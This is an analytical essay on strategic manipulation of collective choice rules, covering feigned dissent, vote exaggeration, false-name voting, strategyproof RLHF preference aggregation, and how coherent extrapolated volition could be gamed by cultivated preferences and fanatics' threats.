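A division is efficient if no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2005 that no rule is always efficient, strategyproof and consistent with individual fair share.

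An example from Aziz and colleagues shows how a person can gain by feigning dissent. Person 1 likes projects a and b, person 2 likes only b, and person 3 likes only c. Spending anything on a would be inefficient, because b pleases both person 1 and person 2. The egalitarian rule, which helps the worst-off first, therefore gives half the budget to b and half to c. If person 1 claims to like only a, the rule gives each project a third. Person 1 still likes b, so the share of the budget spent on projects they like rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the share for each of the other two people falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

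A strategyproof rule would have to take all the money for a from b, which person 1 already benefits from. One way to do this is to let each person direct a fixed 1/n of the budget. If person 1 is honest, they put their third into b, which gets 2/3 in total. If they claim to like only a, then a and b get 1/3 each, and person 1 gains nothing.

However, separate portions can waste money. In another example from Aziz and colleagues, slightly simplified, person 1 likes only d, person 2 likes c and d, person 3 likes a and b, person 4 likes a and c, and person 5 likes b and d. Each person puts their fifth into whichever of their liked projects has the most supporters, splitting it equally if projects tie. Project a then gets 20%, b and c get 10% each, and d gets 60%. Moving b's 10% to a and c's 10% to d would raise person 1's share from 60% to 70% and leave everyone else's unchanged, but no single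 person has a reason to make that change.

This is only a sketch of the conflict, since a full proof must also exclude rules that don't use fixed portions. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Dominik Peters and Christian Stricker gave such a proof in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* (2021), using a much weaker fairness condition. They required only that everyone get a positive share, meaning that each person likes at least one project that receives some money, however little. They showed that with at least four projects and six people, no rule is efficient, strategyproof and certain to give everyone a positive share.

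Any two of the three properties are compatible. Giving everything to the most popular project is efficient and strategyproof, but minorities may get nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule, the method of fixed portions in the last example, is strategyproof and fair but inefficient. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of everyone's utilities, is efficient and fair but not strategyproof. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) looks for fair and efficient rules that are only approximately strategyproof.

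### Rules that resist feigned dissent

The conditional utilitarian rule is a variant of random dictatorship. Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. Nobody can gain by lying, because a voter's report matters only if that voter is chosen, and then honesty is best. A group of 10% gets its way 10% of the time, so each group's chance of deciding the outcome is proportional to its size. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, for strict rankings of three or more options, every strategyproof lottery rule that respects unanimous wishes is a random dictatorship, though some voters may have better odds than others.

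How much this wastes depends on what is being decided. When a budget or a timetable can be divided, nobody has to draw lots, and the waste is limited. Aziz and colleagues prove a bound for the conditional utilitarian rule. It implies that, with 1,000 people, no other division could give everyone more than about 3.7 times what they get under the rule. For a single irreversible decision, random dictatorship gives one fanatic among 100 people a 1% chance of deciding the whole outcome. Cederborg objected to lottery-based bargaining in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) on similar grounds.

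Another remedy is to exclude people from whatever they claim to dislike. In the three-person example, person 1 then can't enjoy b after claiming to dislike it, so the lie reduces their share from 1/2 to 1/3. Aziz and colleagues prove that, with exclusion, nobody can gain by lying under the egalitarian rule, and the rule remains efficient. Exclusion is practical for club meetings or cable television, but nobody can be excluded from a law or a cleaner river. The egalitarian rule also treats 1,000 people with the same preferences exactly like one person. The Nash rule takes the number of people into account, but people can manipulate it even with exclusion.

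It is easier to design rules that resist manipulation if we restrict the preferences people can have. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan, 2019) studies rules that combine people's proposals for dividing a whole budget. Averaging the proposals would be proportional but easy to manipulate. Suppose three residents want to give a library 60%, 60% and 30% of a budget, with the rest going to a park. The average is 50%. The third resident can lower it to 40%, which is closer to the 30% they want, by proposing 0% for the library.

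The proposed alternative, the independent markets mechanism, uses a median. For three residents and two projects, it adds four artificial proposals of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% for the library, and takes the middle one of the seven. If everyone proposes honestly, the result is 60%. It stays the same if the third resident proposes 0%, because that resident's honest proposal was already below the middle and lowering it has no effect. If two residents want everything for the library and one wants nothing, the result is 67%, in proportion to their numbers. With more than two projects, the mechanism shifts the artificial proposals until the medians add up to the whole budget.

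This mechanism is strategyproof if each person has one ideal division and judges any other by adding up how far each project's share is from the ideal. That excludes someone who wants a swimming pool only if there is also a bus to it. The mechanism is not always efficient, and it is proportional only in the narrow sense that, when each person wants the whole budget to go to a single project, each project's share of the budget matches its share of supporters. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) therefore uses the distance from the average proposal as a broader measure of disproportion. In the library example, each project's share is 10 percentage points away from the average.

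### Exaggerated intensity

Some protections, such as Yudkowsky's coherence rules, depend on how strongly people object. If people report the strength themselves, they can claim to object strongly without giving anything up.

Suppose that 100 people vote on four proposals under a rule that counts a strong objection as three votes, and that 70 mildly favour all four while 30 mildly oppose them. If the 30 opponents all claim to object strongly, they have 90 votes to the supporters' 70 and block every proposal. Any group of more than 25 can do this. If supporters can claim strong feelings too, everyone will, and the rule gives the same results as an ordinary majority vote.

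When people have a limited budget of votes, exaggerating on one decision leaves them fewer votes for the others. Under storable votes, a system proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, people receive a stock of votes for a series of decisions and can save them for the ones that matter most to them. In the example, if everyone has four votes for the four proposals and the supporters cast one on each, the opponents can block one proposal by casting three or four votes each against it. Blocking two would take more than 140 votes, and they have only 120. Casella showed that in equilibrium people cast more votes on the decisions they care about more.

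Quadratic voting makes it harder to concentrate votes, because casting v votes on one proposal takes v² credits. A person with four credits can cast one vote on each of the four proposals or two votes on a single one. The 30 opponents can now cast at most 60 votes against any proposal, too few to block it. A group would need at least 34 members to block one.

| Rule | Most votes one person can cast on a proposal | Smallest group that can block a proposal | Proposals that 30 opponents can block |
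|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong objection" counts triple | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| Storable votes | 4 | 21 | 1 |
| Quadratic prices | 2 | 34 | 0 |

The prices are quadratic so that each additional vote costs more than the last (1 credit, then 3, then 5). People stop buying when the next vote is no longer worth its price, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. At a flat price, people would do better to spend everything on the issue where their votes count most.

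Neither system is strategyproof. Someone who expects a proposal to pass anyway can free-ride within the rules by saving their votes for another one. The numbers in the table assume that supporters don't concentrate their votes in response. How someone divides their budget shows only which issues matter most to them, so a person who cares little about anything has as much influence as a person with a great deal at stake. Quadratic voting also rewards anyone who can vote under several names, because the first votes under each name use the least of the budget.

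### Strategic reports in preference learning

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that standard methods can amount to a Borda count, which scores options by how many others they beat. Labelers can then gain by misreporting their preferences.

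In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two methods designed for labelers who disagree. One maximises average welfare and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the welfare of the worst-off labeler. Neither is strategyproof. Under the averaging method, a single labeler who disagrees with everyone else can gain great influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that no labeler actually cares about. In the worst case, almost all the achievable welfare is lost.

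Preventing this completely also sharply limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k labelers, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, or a tenth for ten labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by treating outputs as candidates. A strategyproof method must either follow one labeler or always choose between the same two outputs. Following one labeler gives all the others a bad output if they want the opposite, and the two fixed outputs may be worthless to everyone.

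Restricting the problem can avoid this worst-case limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median across labelers for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Labelers can gain less by lying as each of them makes more comparisons, and the result approaches the best achievable one as the number of labelers also grows. The median resists exaggeration for the same reason as in the library example. However, it also gives no extra influence to a minority whose strong feelings are genuine, because moving a value further from the median does not change the median.

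Payments can preserve information about intensity. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a standard scheme in which people pay for the loss their reports impose on others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts labelers' weights over time and aims to give honest workers more long-term influence or pay than dishonest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier design of this type as a search for the most accurate labeler. Such a search suits questions with a correct answer better than disputes about values.

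*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which ordinary RLHF is nearly strategyproof. If labelers can misreport which output they prefer but not how strongly, the method converges to a strategyproof rule that decides issue by issue. Real labelers are less consistent, and how often they choose one output over another conveys how strongly they prefer it. They can therefore exaggerate, but the resulting departure from the strategyproof rule is small if every labeler has a clear preference on every question. Conveying intensity makes manipulation possible in this setting, but a small minority would need to convey it to get more weight than its numbers.

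## What changes when preferences are read instead of reported

People can feign dissent only if a rule relies on what they say they want. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would rely on models of their minds instead, which seems to remove the problem.

### The case for reading minds

In the last section, voter 3 opposed two proposals they liked in order to win a third issue. A system that read voter 3's preferences from a model of their mind would count both proposals as wins. A false ballot wouldn't change this, because the system wouldn't use ballots.

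Reading preferences directly would also give designers more rules to choose from. The Nash rule for budgets, for example, would lose its main fault, which is that people can manipulate it by lying. Designers could also give extra weight to a minority with genuinely strong feelings, which median rules can't do without losing their resistance to exaggeration.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest a similar way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They describe a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Real voters often have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, but whoever imagines a parliament can stipulate that its delegates report theirs truthfully.

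This argument requires the AI to read people's minds directly. If it inferred their wishes from their letters and purchases, someone could spend years writing angry letters to mislead it. Even perfect mind-reading would leave other ways to game the rules. People can change what they want, the modelled minds can reason strategically, and a sincere preference can provide the same leverage as a bluff.

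### Changing what one wants

A real change of preference doesn't benefit a person in the same way as a lie. In the earlier example of three people sharing a budget, person 1 likes projects a and b but claims to like only a. Each of the three projects then gets a third of the budget, so two thirds goes to projects person 1 likes, instead of half. If person 1 really came to like only a, the split would be the same, but only one third would go to a project they like.

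Now suppose that person 1 really stops liking b. The budget is again split into thirds, but person 1 enjoys only the third that goes to a. They are worse off by their new tastes than before the change, and have gained only by their old ones. Someone who wants a larger share for their own enjoyment therefore has little reason to change their tastes this way.

The calculation is different if person 1 cares about *a* as a cause. If they want *a* to receive money whether or not they enjoy it, they have succeeded. The gain is clearer still when someone changes other people's preferences, because a leader who raises a community to want only *a* can keep their own tastes and enjoy both *a* and *b*.

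Whether such changes survive extrapolation depends on what supports them. Arbital gives two examples of preferences that wouldn't survive. Someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations would change their mind. Someone else believes they want to outlaw green shoes out of goodness, but a printout of their emotions would reveal bitterness towards people who wear them. Extrapolation would change both preferences because each person has something left to learn or consider.

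Suppose a landowner nurses a grievance against a neighbouring town until he can't bear to see it receive anything. If he wrongly believes the town stole his land, learning the truth may end the grievance. If the town really did take a metre of land and he trained himself to mind it enormously, his belief about the town is already true. If he saw his own mind clearly, he would realise that he cultivated the anger to gain a larger share. He might be ashamed of that, or proud of the effort he put in.

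Yudkowsky could leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred hoped to outgrow his hatred. A careful manipulator would avoid having any such hope. Arbital includes greater self-control in extrapolation, but acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Someone who could edit their own mind could go further than the landowner and install a preference that doesn't depend on any belief, along with a wish to keep it. Knowing more would then give them no reason to abandon it.

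Children raised in a community founded to gain influence pose a harder problem, because their parents acted strategically but the children's own preferences are sincere. Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together" might weaken these preferences by exposing the children to outsiders. But many sincere religious minorities also get their values from their upbringing and from some separation from the majority, so an extrapolation strong enough to remove the strategically instilled values would probably remove theirs too.

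### The advantage of being single-minded

Some rules for combining preferences would favor people with particular kinds of mind. Suppose an AI gives each person a utility function, which assigns every option a number for how much that person wants it. The AI then chooses the option with the highest total across everyone. Anyone with larger numbers would have more influence, so the AI first rescales the functions to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread.

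Cederborg examined this rule in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), using the example of Bob, who gives the maximum value to exactly one option and the minimum to all others. Most people consider many options nearly ideal and many nearly the worst possible. Cederborg argues that Bob would outvote billions of such people.

For example, suppose there are a million options. Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest, so his numbers have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.001. Rescaling this to 1 puts his favourite about 1,000 points above everything else. Someone who gives 1 to half of the options and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rescaling leaves a gap of only 2 points between the options they like and those they dislike. Bob can outvote about 500 such people, even if his favourite is among the worst options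 for all of them. To outvote 8 billion, he would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, which is not many for an AI choosing among all the ways it could design a successor or reorganise the world.

Bob doesn't need to lie, because his influence comes from the shape of his real preferences. Anyone who can modify their own mind could acquire preferences of the same shape, but would then be miserable with every outcome except one. As with the budget, the strategy makes more sense for someone devoted to a cause, or for someone who can give these preferences to other people.

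### Whether cultivated preferences deserve protection

If extrapolation leaves a cultivated preference in place, a rule might still give it no extra weight. Philosophers have debated a similar question about expensive tastes. If justice required making people equal in welfare, someone who taught themselves to need champagne would be owed more money than someone content with beer. Ronald Dworkin took this as one reason to reject equality of welfare, and he proposed equality of resources instead.

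A protection rule can use the same distinction. Guaranteeing people a minimum level of satisfaction gives them a reason to become harder to please, but guaranteeing them a minimum of resources does not. CEV is more exposed to this problem because it combines people's wants directly.

Other egalitarians replied to Dworkin that society can aim at equal welfare and still refuse to compensate people for tastes they chose. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2006) describes a version of this view in which people are not responsible for tastes they were born with, or perhaps for those they acquired through socialisation when young. On this view, they should get no compensation for tastes they freely chose to cultivate, or would hypothetically have chosen.

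On this view, the landowner would get nothing for his grievance. The children in the planted community would still qualify unless they would have chosen their values anyway. But many sincere believers would have chosen their faith even if they hadn't been born into it, and converts did choose theirs. Using this test for minority protection would therefore exclude some of the people most committed to their values.

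A narrower test would exclude only preferences that someone acquired in order to gain protection. Mind-reading has an advantage here, because a model of a mind could reveal motives that a ballot doesn't. The test would catch the landowner without penalising a convert. It would not catch the children, who never had the motive themselves, unless the rule also held them responsible for their parents' motives.

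People can also come to want less because they have little. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to ask why a just society should aim to satisfy wants that have already adapted to what people can get. A minority that has lived for generations without land or schools may have stopped wanting them. An AI that accurately read the minds of people in that minority could find them content and give them less than it gives a minority that still wants these things. A majority could exploit this by keeping a group deprived until it no longer objects.

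More knowledge helps the fox if he falsely believes that the grapes are sour, but not if he has simply stopped wanting them, because then he is not mistaken about anything. Philosophers who build on Elster distinguish this kind of adaptation, which happens without the person's awareness and which they see as a threat to autonomy, from deliberately shaping one's own character, which they see as a possible expression of autonomy. By that standard, the landowner's grievance could be more authentically his own than the resignation of a deprived minority. A test of authenticity would then favour the manipulator over the people who had adapted, which is the opposite of what the test of choice would do.

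### Deleting strategic thoughts

The modelled people can also behave strategically while the AI extrapolates them, because someone who knows everything the AI knows also knows how it will use their preferences. Arbital addresses this in its safeguard against a selfish majority, which lets the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, veto the result for everyone. If an extrapolated person worries about this safeguard, the AI deletes the worry and continues the extrapolation without it.

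If the contributors reject the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again in a third stage, leaving out any decision process that would ignore other people's wishes or welfare if it had unchecked power. It again deletes concerns about the coming check. The contributors vote on this fallback too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

Without these deletions, the veto could affect the result before anyone used it. In Arbital's example, a majority is content to own artificial people. Members of that majority who expected the contributors to veto open slavery might settle for the harshest form of servitude that would still pass. The contributors would then have more influence than an occasional veto, but they would be judging a proposal designed to get past them. Arbital's stated reason for deleting the worry refers to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy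 partly for how others will respond when they predict it. Such an agent could respond to the check just because it knows the check exists.

However, the deletion may remove more than strategy. Someone might object to the veto because they think it wrong for an AI's builders to overrule everyone else. This is both a moral objection to the procedure and a concern about being checked, and minorities outside the project have particular reason to hold it. If the AI deletes it, the extrapolation can't show how many people would reject the arrangement.

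Concern about rejection is also part of how many people reason about right and wrong. Under some moral theories, people should act only on principles that others could not reasonably reject, so a person who follows one constantly asks who might object to a proposal and why. Deleting the thought "the contributors might object" while keeping "others might object" would require a fine distinction. A crude deletion could remove part of the person's moral reasoning and make them look more selfish than they are.

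The procedure also conflicts with the aim of extrapolation. CEV is meant to find what people would want if they knew more, but here the AI must stop them from acting on something important that they would know. The parliamentary model needs similar ignorance. In *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), delegates act as if chance would settle the vote, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes, which gives a majority a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the drawbacks of leaving the decision to chance.

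Newberry and Ord admit that delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but say that the designer of an imaginary one can stipulate that they don't. This is harder when the delegates represent people who may have read the proposal. If the delegates of a 51% majority realised that the lottery was fictional, they would have no reason to bargain. The AI would have to make them forget the trick and stop them working it out again, though they would be far better at reasoning than the people they represent.

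Deletion also can't remove strategy that someone has already turned into a preference. A negotiator who expects the AI to delete the thought "I should refuse in order to get more" could train themselves beforehand to find any compromise humiliating. The AI would then find a genuine hatred of compromise and no strategic concern to delete.

### When the threat is sincere

Bostrom designed the fictional lottery to protect small groups. In his example, someone gives egoism a probability of 90% and utilitarianism 10%. The parliament mostly serves the person's own interests, but it follows utilitarianism on some of the issues that are most important under that theory, so the person might donate part of their income to reducing existential risks. Newberry and Ord add that the model resists fanaticism. A theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability, so a theory that rates more decisions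 as high-stakes doesn't gain more influence overall.

That defence covers a theory that attaches great importance to its own goals. It fails if a delegate can credibly demand something the others dread, because the delegate's leverage then depends on how much the others stand to lose. Cederborg points out that this rarely matters when one person is weighing moral theories, because few of those theories aim to hurt one another. Among billions of people, however, some will certainly want to hurt others.

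The lottery is the delegates' random-dictator baseline, meaning what they expect if talks fail and a randomly chosen person decides everything. Yudkowsky worked through an example in his 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose that 1% of people are spoilants, who genuinely want outcomes that are terrible for everyone else. With the same resources, a spoilant can do 100 units of harm for each unit of good that anyone else can do. If talks fail, the others have a 99% chance of getting at most 1 unit and a 1% chance of losing 100. They expect

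0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

They would therefore prefer getting nothing, worth 0, to the baseline. The spoilants can demand that the AI use all resources as they wish, in return for promising to do no harm.

How much the spoilants get depends on what else they want. If each outcome's value to them is the exact negative of its value to everyone else, the baseline is worth 0.01 to them and −0.01 to the others. Neither side can improve on this without making the other worse off, so any agreement leaves the others at −0.01. If the spoilants also want something harmless, such as land, the others might negotiate a better outcome than −0.01.

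The next table shows how the value of the baseline to the other people varies with the number of spoilants and the harm they can do. A lower value means the others would accept a worse deal to avoid the lottery.

| Spoilants in the population | 10 units of harm per unit of good | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.890 | −0.010 | −9.010 |
| 0.5% | 0.945 | 0.495 | −4.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |

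Cederborg stresses that those who want to do more harm have more power. A group that wanted only minor harm could ask for only minor concessions. When the lottery's value is well below zero, the others would accept some guaranteed harm to avoid it. In Cederborg's original post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the fanatics give up their vote for the maximum punishment of the heretics in exchange for a lesser one. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, because the AI can always find a far worse one.

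Mind-reading doesn't prevent this, and may even strengthen the fanatics' position. In ordinary negotiations, people might suspect that a threat is a bluff and refuse to give in. Here the AI has examined the fanatics' minds and confirmed that they mean it. Because a bluffer would get nothing, anyone who wants such leverage has a reason to develop real hatred.

Yudkowsky accepted this objection and wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that he might be an example himself. Dropping the lottery removes the spoilants' advantage but restores the problem the lottery was meant to solve. In Cederborg's example, a united majority of 51% that thinks it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49% could then do so without having to bargain.

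Another proposed repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for options that leave everyone better off than they would be without the AI. This rules out torture, and it can work if fanatics will accept sparing heretics in return for enough compensation. Suppose one fanatic resents each cake that a heretic receives as much as he enjoys a cake himself. If he gets eleven cakes and nine heretics get one each, he still gains the equivalent of two cakes. Cederborg argues that no compensation is enough for some people. If even one person would rather have no AI than a powerful one that spares heretics, and one heretic refuses to be punished, no option satisfies both of them, so a sincere preference acts as a veto over everything.

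### Would such preferences survive extrapolation?

Cederborg's critics reply that extrapolation would change the fanatics, because the idea of a heretic may make no sense to someone who knows the truth about the universe. Many moral disagreements come from differences in experience and knowledge, which extrapolation would reduce. If hatred depends on error, an AI that corrects errors should remove much of it before negotiations begin.

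In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg says that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture has recurred throughout history. He attributes this to a common feature of human morality, found even among people sincerely trying to do good. The history shows that such beliefs are common, but it is weaker evidence that they would survive extrapolation, because many people who held them also held factual beliefs about God and the soul that more knowledge might change.

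His stronger answer is that these values may not rest on a false premise that could be corrected. Someone may feel, without having reasoned their way to it, that a ruler who fails to punish a certain wrong is unethical. Even discovering an objective morality that forbids the punishment would change their mind only if they cared more about following that morality than about punishing the wrong. Programmers could adjust the extrapolation until nobody wanted to punish anyone, but they would then be rewriting people's values, which Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid.

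The dispute depends partly on how many fanatics would have to change. Under the repair that requires everyone to benefit, a single remaining fanatic can be enough to cause the problem. Under the random-dictator baseline, the number who remain matters. If spoilants can do 100 units of harm per unit of good, halving their share of the population from 1% to 0.5% raises the baseline from −0.01 to about 0.5. A single spoilant among 8 billion people would make the baseline worthless only if that person could do about 8 billion units of harm per unit of good.

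Cederborg thinks ratios of this size are possible. In his example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. If the heretic's concern grows in proportion to the suffering, one spoilant would be more than enough. If it levels off, a few fanatics could remain unchanged by extrapolation without gaining control of the future.

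People who wanted this leverage could also raise the share of spoilants before the AI reads anyone's mind, by cultivating the necessary hatred in themselves or their children. They could choose a form of hatred that doesn't depend on any factual belief.

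## Copies and false names

Persuading or raising more people to share a view takes years. It is quicker to take part under several names.

In the running example, the 12 members of group C receive 18 units. If they invent seven more members, C lists 19 names, still below the limit of 20, and receives 28.5 units, about 2.4 for each real person. The proportional rule, the only one that resists both splitting and merging, does not prevent this. If C invents 12 members under that rule, it has 24 of the 112 names and receives 21.4 units instead of 12.

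Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) give a real case in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. In the worldwide poll to choose the New Seven Wonders of the World, anyone with an email address could vote online and could vote again with a second address.

False names can also defeat strategyproof rules, which nobody can manipulate by lying under one name. Suppose a seller offers two items, and one bidder would pay $100 for the pair and another would pay $80. Neither has any use for a single item. In a well-known type of strategyproof auction, each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won, so the first bidder gets the pair for $80. But the second bidder can register two names and bid $80 for one item under each. Together these bids beat $100, and each name pays only $20, because that plus the other name's $80 would have been enough to win. The second bidder gets the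 pair for $40. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction for several items can be false-name-proof, meaning that bidders never gain by using extra names, and also always give the items to the people who value them most.

### Why repeated votes can't count

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, work with three requirements:

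- Under the weak form of false-name-proofness, nobody ever gains by casting extra votes identical to their own.
- Under the strong form, nobody ever gains by casting extra votes of any kind.
- Under participation, nobody ever gains by abstaining.

Most earlier work uses the strong form. The weak form covers the simplest kind of cheating, such as reloading a web page and clicking the same option again. The participation condition is needed because a rule could otherwise deter extra votes by making votes harmful to the people who cast them. If the less popular of two options always won, repeating a vote would never help, but people would do better not to vote.

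Together, the weak form and participation imply that repeating a vote doesn't change the outcome. Suppose Ann votes in an election that doesn't use randomness, and option X wins. Suppose also that Y wins when one more vote with Ann's ranking is added.

1. The extra vote could be a false name of Ann's. By the weak form, she can't gain from it, so she likes X at least as much as Y.
2. The extra vote could also come from Ben, a separate person who agrees with Ann. By participation, he can't gain by abstaining, so he likes Y at least as much as X.

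The ballots are the same in both cases, so both conclusions must hold. Since Ann and Ben have the same ranking, with no ties, X and Y must be the same option.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that it can't matter which voter casts which ballot. If a rule gave special influence to one name, other people would have a reason to use that name. In their example, a planner wants to follow a public figure's views on a social network. If that person has no account, an impostor can open one in their name.

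The result therefore depends only on which rankings appear on the ballots, not on how many people submit each one, so a vote of 99 to 1 has the same result as a vote of 1 to 1.

A rule whose result depends only on the set of ballots cannot treat the options equally without using chance. A rule is neutral if exchanging the names of the options on every ballot also exchanges them in the result. Suppose one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. Exchanging the names gives each person the other's ballot, so the set of ballots is unchanged and the winner must stay the same. But neutrality requires the other option to win. With three options, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B lead to the same contradiction when we replace A with B, B with C and C with A.

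People may still be able to manipulate a rule that ignores repeated ballots by submitting several different ones. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a rule in which each voter lists the projects they want, and a project passes if more than half of the different lists include it. Suppose 50 people want only a library, 30 want only a park and 20 want only a pool. There are three different lists, each project is on one of them, and nothing passes. A library supporter gains nothing by submitting their own list again, but if they also submit "library and park" and "library and pool", three of the five different lists include the library, and only the library passes.

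### One dissenter against 99

A lottery can treat the options equally. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every neutral rule, with or without chance, that satisfies participation and the strong form. They all work as follows:

1. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If anyone disagrees, a fair coin decides between the two.

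Suppose the rule draws a pair of options, and 99 people prefer the first while one person prefers the second. The fair coin gives each option a 50% chance. The rule resists false names, but it gives a lone dissenter as much influence as 99 people.

With only two options, this follows from applying the argument about Ann and Ben to the probability that their favourite wins. One more vote for the favourite can't raise that probability under the weak form or lower it under participation. The probability is therefore the same at 99 to 1 as at 1 to 1, where neutrality makes it one half.

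The rule wastes even more when there are many options, because a unanimous favourite wins only if the rule draws it as part of the pair. That happens two times in three with three options and one time in five with ten.

Random dictatorship follows vote counts much more closely, giving one dissenter among 100 people a 1% chance of getting their way. But as Conitzer and Yokoo point out, it isn't false-name-proof. With 98 false names, the dissenter would have 99 of the 198 votes and a 50% chance, the same chance Conitzer's rule gives them without any false names.

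This protects minorities generously but indiscriminately. A group of 40 facing 60 opponents does no better than one person facing 99, even if that person has little at stake.

### Items that need one vote or all of them

Another approach is to stop treating every outcome alike. Fioravanti and Jordi Massó did this in 2024 for decisions about a set of items, such as projects to fund or candidates to hire. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that Fioravanti and Massó assumed voters have separable preferences, meaning that adding an item a voter likes always improves the set for that voter, and adding one they dislike always makes it worse.

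If a rule is strategyproof, satisfies the weak form and can produce any set of items, each item needs either a single vote or a unanimous vote to be chosen. The requirement can differ between items, but it can't change with the size of the electorate.

The reason is easiest to see for rules that set a quota of votes for each item. Suppose an item needs q votes when there are n voters, where 1 < q < n, and the voters involved care most about this item.

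1. If q − 1 people support the item, it fails. One of them could cast a second vote, so that q of n + 1 votes support it. To make this pointless, the item must still fail.
2. If q people support the item, it passes. One of its opponents could cast a second vote, so that again q of n + 1 votes support it. To make this pointless, the item must still pass.

The same votes can't lead to both results, so no such quota works. The contradiction doesn't arise if q is 1, because the first case then has no supporter to cast a second vote, or if q is n, because the second case then has no opponent.

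The result depends on separable preferences. Suppose a voter would like to hire either of two professors but not both, because the two would quarrel. She votes for the first, someone else votes for the second, and one vote is enough to hire each. Both get the job, which is her worst outcome, so she would have done better to abstain. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters can have any preferences over sets, no rule that allows every set to win, treats items alike and uses only each voter's favourite set can satisfy both the weak form and participation.

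### Gaming a 10% veto

A veto rule sets how many objections block a proposal. The proposal needs unanimous support if one objection is enough to block it, and only one supporter if everyone has to object. Every threshold between these two can be gamed.

Suppose that 100 people vote and that objections from at least 10% of voters block a proposal. A lone objector who adds c false names will have 1 + c objections among 100 + c votes. To block the proposal, they need

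(1 + c) / (100 + c) ≥ 0.1,

which means that c must be at least 10. With 10 false names, there are 11 objections among 110 votes, exactly 10%.

Supporters of a proposal can also cheat by adding false names. Suppose 11 of 100 real voters object, which is enough for a veto. If supporters add 11 false names, the objectors cast only 11 of 111 votes, or 9.9%, so they lose their veto and the proposal passes.

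The next table shows how many false names each side needs under different thresholds. The last column assumes one more real objector than the threshold requires.

| Share of votes needed to block | False names a lone objector needs | False names supporters need to overcome a real minority |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 21 (against 6 objectors) |
| 10% | 10 | 11 (against 11 objectors) |
| 25% | 32 | 5 (against 26 objectors) |
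| 50% | 98 | 3 (against 51 objectors) |

A higher threshold makes a blocking minority harder to fake but easier to dilute. A designer could prevent dilution by requiring a fixed number of objections, such as ten, regardless of how many people vote. Extra supporters then make no difference, but a lone objector needs only nine false names to block the proposal. If the rule instead requires 91 votes in favour, objectors gain nothing from false names, but supporters can invent as many votes as they lack.

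Giving every person a veto avoids these manipulations but lets one fanatic block everything. Cederborg's personal veto is just as resistant to false names, and its narrower scope limits how much a fanatic can block.

### When false names cost something

The results so far assume that people can create false names without effort or expense. In practice, they may have to open another email account or solve a puzzle designed to stop automated registration. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies how much even a small burden of this kind helps.

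They considered two options. Each voter values a win for their favourite at 1 and a loss at 0. Their first vote is free, and every extra vote costs them c. An extra vote is then not worth casting if it raises their favourite's chance of winning by c or less. The best rule raises that chance as fast as this limit allows. If both options have votes, the leading option wins with probability

min{1, 1/2 + c × lead},

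where the lead is the difference in votes. An option with no votes against it always wins.

If c is 0.15, for example, an option that leads by 2 votes to 1 has a 65% chance of winning. At 3 to 1 it has an 80% chance, and at 5 to 1 it is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral rule that satisfies participation and is false-name-proof at this cost ever gives the leading option a better chance.

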